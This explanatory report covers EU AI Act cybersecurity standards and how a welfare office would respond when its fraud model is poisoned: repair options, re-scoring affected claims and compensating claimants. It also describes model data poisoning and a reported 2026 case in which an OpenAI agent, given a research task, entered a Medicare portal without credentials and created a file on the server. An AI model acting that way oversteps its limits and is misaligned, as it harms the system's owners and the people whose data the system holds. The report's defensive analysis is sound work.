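Once a standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system which follows it meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that CEN and CENELEC first publish the standard, and the Commission then checks it against the Act and cites it if satisfied.

By early December 2026, the Commission had cited only one AI Act standard, EN 18286 on quality management, which gives a presumption of conformity only with Article 17, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). It became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. A provider that follows it still has no presumption of conformity for cybersecurity. The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard gave a planned publication date of 12 January 2027, after which the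 Commission would have to review the standard.

The standards are late. CEN and CENELEC missed an April 2025 deadline and then an August one, according to a briefing by the European Parliament's research service reported in the Cypriot newspaper Politis' *Σε πλήρη εφαρμογή η Πράξη της ΕΕ για την ΤΝ*. The European Union's amending regulation (2026) gives this delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

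To save time, the standards bodies can now skip the final vote on a draft if the earlier consultation goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they will then deal with the comments in the next version. A rights group could identify a fault during the consultation and still see the standard published with it. The bodies describe the measure as exceptional and temporary, and providers need a standard to work from. But a presumption of conformity is a substantial benefit to give a standard when criticisms of it haven't been answered.

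Participation is also in dispute. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), a complainant questioned the transparency of the process and the range of experts on the committee, and in November 2026 Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to ensure greater transparency. The dispute matters beyond procedure because the people who write an acceptance criterion decide how much risk others will bear.

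### Useful baselines, weak evidence

The case for standards is strongest in small organisations. A welfare office with two engineers won't design a complete security programme on its own. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents its standard as a set of minimum requirements for everyone in the supply chain. Instead of letting each supplier decide what counts as secure, the office can use the standard to require hashes of model files, an inventory of components and a tested recovery plan in its contracts.

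The objection is that an organisation can collect documents instead of learning whether its protections work. *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, has a checklist with yes-or-no questions about whether a provider has completed and recorded robustness tests. The welfare office could answer "yes" both after the round with no leaks and after the round with 12. Under the AI Act, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for public benefits, also assess their own compliance, and no outside body has to look at the results.

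There is also little evidence behind the requirements. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues finds that little is known about how well many safeguards work in real use, and Martinez del Rincon and colleagues likewise noted a lack of real-world evaluations in the research. At best, standards committees can require organisations to produce the missing evidence. The clauses on attacker knowledge and acceptance criteria in the European draft could help if providers have to report what they find.

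The objection is more serious for some measures than for others. An auditor can test whether the office checks a model file's hash before each use by altering the file and seeing whether the system rejects it, and the result gives her most of what she needs to know. If she confirms only that the office has installed a prompt injection filter, she still knows almost nothing about how many attacks will get through. A standard works well as a checklist for hashes, separate accounts and backups. For filters, classifiers and human review, it should require the results of attacks adapted to those measures, the number of trials and the figures for each group.

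Without waiting for a better standard, the office can put the complete test table, including failures and repair dates, in the technical documentation that the AI Act requires. It can also publish the measures, limits and results while withholding the attack texts. A claimant's adviser could then see that officials wrongly stopped payment in 19 of 100 test files under attack, and ask what the office has done since.

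## Responding when an attack succeeds

Some attacks will get past every test and monitor, so an operator needs a plan for the day it discovers one. Suppose a national welfare office uses the same kind of fraud model as the smaller office in the earlier examples. It scores 2,000 claims a day and selects 100 of them for investigation. An intruder poisons the training data, a new version of the model goes into use, and the monthly fairness check raises an alert 30 days later. By then the tampered model has scored 60,000 claims. The office should:

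1. Stop the model, or at least stop it from triggering suspensions, and close the route the intruder used.
2. Copy the model, data, settings and logs before anyone repairs them.
3. Switch to a fallback that keeps people's payments running.
4. Find out which decisions the attack affected.
5. Put a clean model into use.
6. Correct the past decisions.
7. Notify the authorities and the people concerned.
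8. Compensate those who lost money or suffered other harm.

The office should contain the attack, secure the evidence and start the fallback within hours. Legal deadlines for notification run from when the office becomes aware of the attack, so it has to send a first, incomplete notice while it is still investigating.

### Keeping payments running

Cybernews' *UK government’s benefits system taken offline after cyber incident* reports that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions took its benefits systems offline at 9 p.m. on a Thursday in late November 2026, which blocked new claims for two major benefits the next day. Muhammad Yahya Patel, an adviser at the security company Huntress, approved of the decision, saying "Contain first, investigate second." He added that every hour offline has consequences for people who can't afford to wait. The prime minister told MPs that AI had enabled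 the attack, according to ASPI's *Early Edition* (2026). The attackers targeted the department's computer systems and not, as far as is known, an AI model. Claimants need the same kind of fallback in either case.

The Department for Work and Pensions' *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* describes that fallback. Regular payments continued, and people with urgent claims could phone. The department promised to backdate new claims where appropriate and not to penalise anyone who missed an appointment because of the attack. Staff would contact claimants if a missed deadline might affect their payment.

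This protected existing claimants better than new ones, since backdated payments arrive too late for this week's rent. A fallback also needs enough staff. The department makes 2.5 million payments each working day, and Media Drum World's *DWP cyber-attack* (2026) repeats a Guardian report that staff might have to handle tens of thousands of them by hand.

The national office can manage without its fraud model for a while by paying claims first and checking them later. If 30 of the 100 daily investigations normally find fraud, a three-day pause delays about 90 findings. The office can score the claims once a clean model is running. It may not recover all the money it paid on fraudulent claims in the meantime, but honest claimants keep their payments.

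A compromised face matcher is harder to replace, because letting everyone log in would help thieves and blocking all logins would shut out claimants. Until the matcher is safe, the office could continue existing payments, freeze changes to bank details, and check identities in person or by telephone.

### Choosing a repair

The office has four main choices. The times below are rough estimates for a small fraud model.

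| Repair | In its favour | Time | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier version | Fast, and the office knows how it performed | Hours, including tests | The same gap between groups, if the poisoning began earlier; more errors on new kinds of claim |
| Retrain without the suspect data | Removes the cause if the office can identify it | Days to weeks, mostly for checking data | The gap returns, or accuracy falls for a group that lost many honest records |
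| Patch the model or its settings | Leaves everything else unchanged | Hours to days | A slightly altered attack still works, or unrelated decisions change |
| Withdraw the model | Ends its influence on new decisions | Minutes to switch off, weeks to reorganise the work | Backlogs, longer waits, inconsistent decisions |

The repair should depend on the cause of the fault. If someone edited a threshold, restoring the old value is a complete repair. Patching is a poor repair for a poisoned model, because blocking the one trigger that investigators have found may leave others in place, and approximate unlearning is hard to verify.

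In this example, the office should switch the model off, test the previous version on trusted cases, and use that version while it retrains the model. For retraining, it needs a dated copy of the dataset from before the poisoning. It should also set aside the investigation results from the past 30 days, which contain too many foreign-born claimants because investigators were looking at people the tampered model had picked.

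An office that buys its language model usually can't retrain it. The office can ask the supplier for an earlier version or stop using the model until the supplier replaces it. Withdrawing the model permanently is the right choice if nobody can determine what the attacker changed, or if repaired versions keep failing to meet the office's own limits.

### Re-running 60,000 claims

Restoring a clean model corrects the handling of future claims but does not change decisions already made. If a claimant's payment stopped on day 10, her claim does not go through the model again. Her file contains an ordinary suspension with an official's name on it. Her deadline for appeal may expire, and other agencies may receive a note that she is under investigation for fraud. If the office declares the incident over once it has repaired the software, she will still be without her money.

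To find her, the office needs four things for every claim: the data as they stood that day, the version of the model, the score, and the official's decision. It first runs the tampered model again on the stored data and checks that the scores match the log. If they don't, it has the wrong data or the wrong version. It then runs the clean model on the same data, one day at a time, because whether the model selects a claim depends on how it ranks among that day's 2,000. These are the invented results:

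| | Foreign-born | Native-born | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claims scored | 15,000 | 45,000 | 60,000 |
| Selected by the tampered model | 1,050 | 1,950 | 3,000 |
| Selected by the clean model | 750 | 2,250 | 3,000 |
| Selected only by the tampered model | 360 | 60 | 420 |
| Selected only by the clean model | 60 | 360 | 420 |

The outcome changes for 840 claims, 1.4% of the total. The monthly totals would have understated the damage. They show only 300 extra foreign-born claimants, because the tampered model wrongly selected 360 and passed over 60 others.

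Officials rejected 110 of the 420 wrong selections and stopped payment in the other 310. The office should restart these 310 payments at once, except where the file contains evidence of fraud that doesn't depend on the score. Officials then have to decide all 310 cases again from scratch, because a program can't redo a human judgement. At 30 minutes a file, this takes 155 hours, or about two working days for ten people.

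Two clean models would also differ on some claims near the cut-off, so the attack may not explain every change. Because the office can't tell which changes the attack caused, it should review all 420 wrong selections.

The office can apply its normal procedure to the 420 claims that only the clean model selected, but it shouldn't stop a payment merely because the tampered model missed a claim. Investigators should also check whether these claims have something in common, such as an employer or bank account, that might reveal what the attacker wanted.

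Both models selected the remaining 2,580 claims, so those selections stand, but the explanation letters gave the tampered model's reasons. The office should work out the reasons again, send corrected letters where the reasons differ, and restart the time limit for appeal.

The office couldn't do most of this without the logs. The case files would show that officials had stopped 2,250 payments in the 30 days, but not which 310 resulted from the attack, and reviewing them all would take 1,125 hours. The files would hold no trace of the people whom the tampered model wrongly passed over. If the office had kept only current data, changes in claimants' income and addresses since the original decisions would distort the re-run. If it hadn't recorded when each version of the model went into use, it wouldn't know which 30 days to examine. It could still restart all 2,250 payments until officials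 had reviewed them. If 30% of those claims were fraudulent, 675 people would receive money they weren't due, and 1,575 honest people would be able to pay their rent. Having logs would be of little more use than having none if an intruder could have altered them unnoticed, so the office makes them tamper-evident.

### Redress

After reversing a wrong decision, the office should pay the arrears without waiting for an application, remove the suspicion of fraud from the file, and tell every agency that received it that it has been withdrawn. A claimant who lost four weekly payments of €150 is owed €600. If she also paid €40 in late-rent charges, a bank statement should be enough for her to recover them. A claimant who lost her home also needs help finding another.

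The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to compensation for financial and other harm caused by a breach of its rules. A successful attack doesn't prove that the office broke those rules, so a claimant who relied on this right alone might wait years for a court to decide. The office owed her the benefit no matter who was at fault, so it should pay her first and then try to recover the cost from the attacker or a negligent supplier.

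Agencies need these procedures even if nobody attacks their systems. According to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*, an Australian royal commission found in 2023 that the Robodebt scheme's automated averaging of welfare recipients' income had not complied with the law. The commission called for plain-language explanations and clear paths for review.

### The Medicare portal

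In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. There was no human attacker. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), OpenAI had assigned an experimental model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), citing emails released in parliament, explains that the agent turned to the Medicare statistics portal after failing to get non-public data from a health institute. It got in without an account or password, read internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records.

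The timeline below combines Information Age's account with dates from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The access and its discovery both happened a day later in Australian time.

| Period in 2026 | What happened by the end of it | Days |
|---|---|---:|
| 18 June to 11 August | OpenAI discovered the access | 54 |
| 11 August to 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal | 30 |
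| 10 to 11 September | Staff opened the email | 1 |
| 11 to 15 September | Staff confirmed the flaw and told the national cyber security centre | 4 |
| 15 to 19 September | The prime minister's office learned of it | 4 |
| 19 to 24 September | The government told the public | 5 |

More than half of the 98 days passed before anyone noticed the access. OpenAI found it only when reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Services Australia's systems had not detected it either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

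ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it spent the next 30 days "validating and investigating the facts". Checking the facts is a good reason to delay a full report, but not a first warning. The flaw was still there when Services Australia confirmed it in September, so somebody else could have used it during those 30 days. OpenAI then wrote to a public mailbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day. An operator should give outsiders an urgent contact that somebody answers at any hour, and set a rule for who must be told of a serious report and how soon.

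At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, admitted that the company's response had been inadequate. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. Kwon said this allowed the company to warn the New South Wales government within 48 hours about another case of improper access. That would be a large improvement, but it is the company's own account of one case. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also acknowledged that they could choose whether to notify anyone, and said they would welcome a legal duty. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the parliamentary committee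 then recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report incidents.

On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review and announced mandatory reporting. According to EconoTimes, the review recommended only that the government "consider" a time limit and a duty to report, and set no start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregator's copy of a news report.

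Similar delays would do much more harm in the national welfare office, where the tampered model wrongly selects 14 people a day. That would be 756 people over 54 days, and another 420 if the office then left the model running for 30 days while it checked the facts.

### Reporting duties in the EU

The AI Act and the GDPR require reports about different things. The table gives the Act's deadlines as adopted in 2024.

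| Rule | Trigger | Who tells whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | The provider tells the national authority that supervises such systems | Immediately after establishing a link to the system or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days of becoming aware; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
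| GDPR, Article 33 | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights at risk | The organisation responsible for the data tells the data protection authority | Without undue delay, and within 72 hours of becoming aware where feasible |
| GDPR, Article 34 | A breach likely to put people's rights at high risk | The same organisation tells the people affected | Without undue delay |

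The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. A fraud model that unlawfully discriminates could therefore qualify even if nobody stole data or suffered physical injury. The authority must then inform the public bodies that protect those rights. Because the high-risk rules were postponed, the fraud model would come under this duty from December 2027.

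Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. The office can switch the model off immediately, but it should keep an untouched copy and report the incident before making repairs.

Under the GDPR, a breach includes the unauthorised alteration of personal data. If the intruder falsified claimants' records to poison the model, the office may have to report the breach even though no data leaked. Editing a fairness threshold probably wouldn't count, because the threshold is not personal data. In the EU, an incident like the one in Australia might fall outside both sets of rules, since the agent apparently opened no personal data and doesn't clearly belong to a high-risk category.

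All these deadlines start when the organisation becomes aware of the incident. A 72-hour limit would have cut OpenAI's 30-day delay to three days, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery. It could also discourage companies from looking for incidents, so lawmakers should combine it with a duty to monitor. HeadTopics reports that Australia is expected to give companies some protection from penalties if they report in time. That could help, as long as it doesn't also protect companies that fail to monitor.

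The British department notified the data protection regulator the day after it took its systems offline. It had no evidence of data loss but knew that the unavailable systems contained personal data. According to AM800 CKLW's *More than 125,000 files compromised in Global Affairs cyberattack* (2026), Canada's foreign ministry said it had directly contacted all of the roughly 4,600 people and organisations affected by an attack on its export permit system. An organisation can contact everyone affected only if it knows whose information the attackers reached.

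### Disclosure in stages

Publishing the details of an attack before the flaw is repaired can help others repeat it. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the time between detecting a flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics. If he is even roughly right, operators have good reason to withhold technical details briefly, but months of secrecy offer little protection because attackers may find the flaw themselves.

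An operator can give each audience what it needs at a different time:

1. On the day of discovery, it privately sends the technical details to whoever can fix the fault and to the national cyber security centre.
2. Within the legal deadlines, it tells regulators what it knows and what it still has to find out. Both the GDPR and Article 73 allow an incomplete first report.
3. As soon as it has identified the people affected, it tells them what happened to their cases, what it has corrected and how to challenge the result.
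4. After the repair, it publishes the cause, the number of people affected and the technical details that others need to protect themselves.

At the outset, the operator should set a date for the last stage, for instance 90 days after discovery, and should have to get an outside authority's approval to postpone it. Otherwise an embarrassed manager could go on claiming indefinitely that the repair is unfinished.

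Criminals may imitate the letters to claimants, so the national office should put no links in them and ask for no bank details. The British department warned that it never asks for personal or financial information by text or email. The office should pay arrears into the account that was on file before the attack, after checking that the intruder hadn't already changed it.

If the office suspects an employee, it may need a few days to copy evidence before it explains the cause to staff or claimants. It can still restart the 310 payments on the first day, because claimants don't need to know how the attack worked to receive their money.
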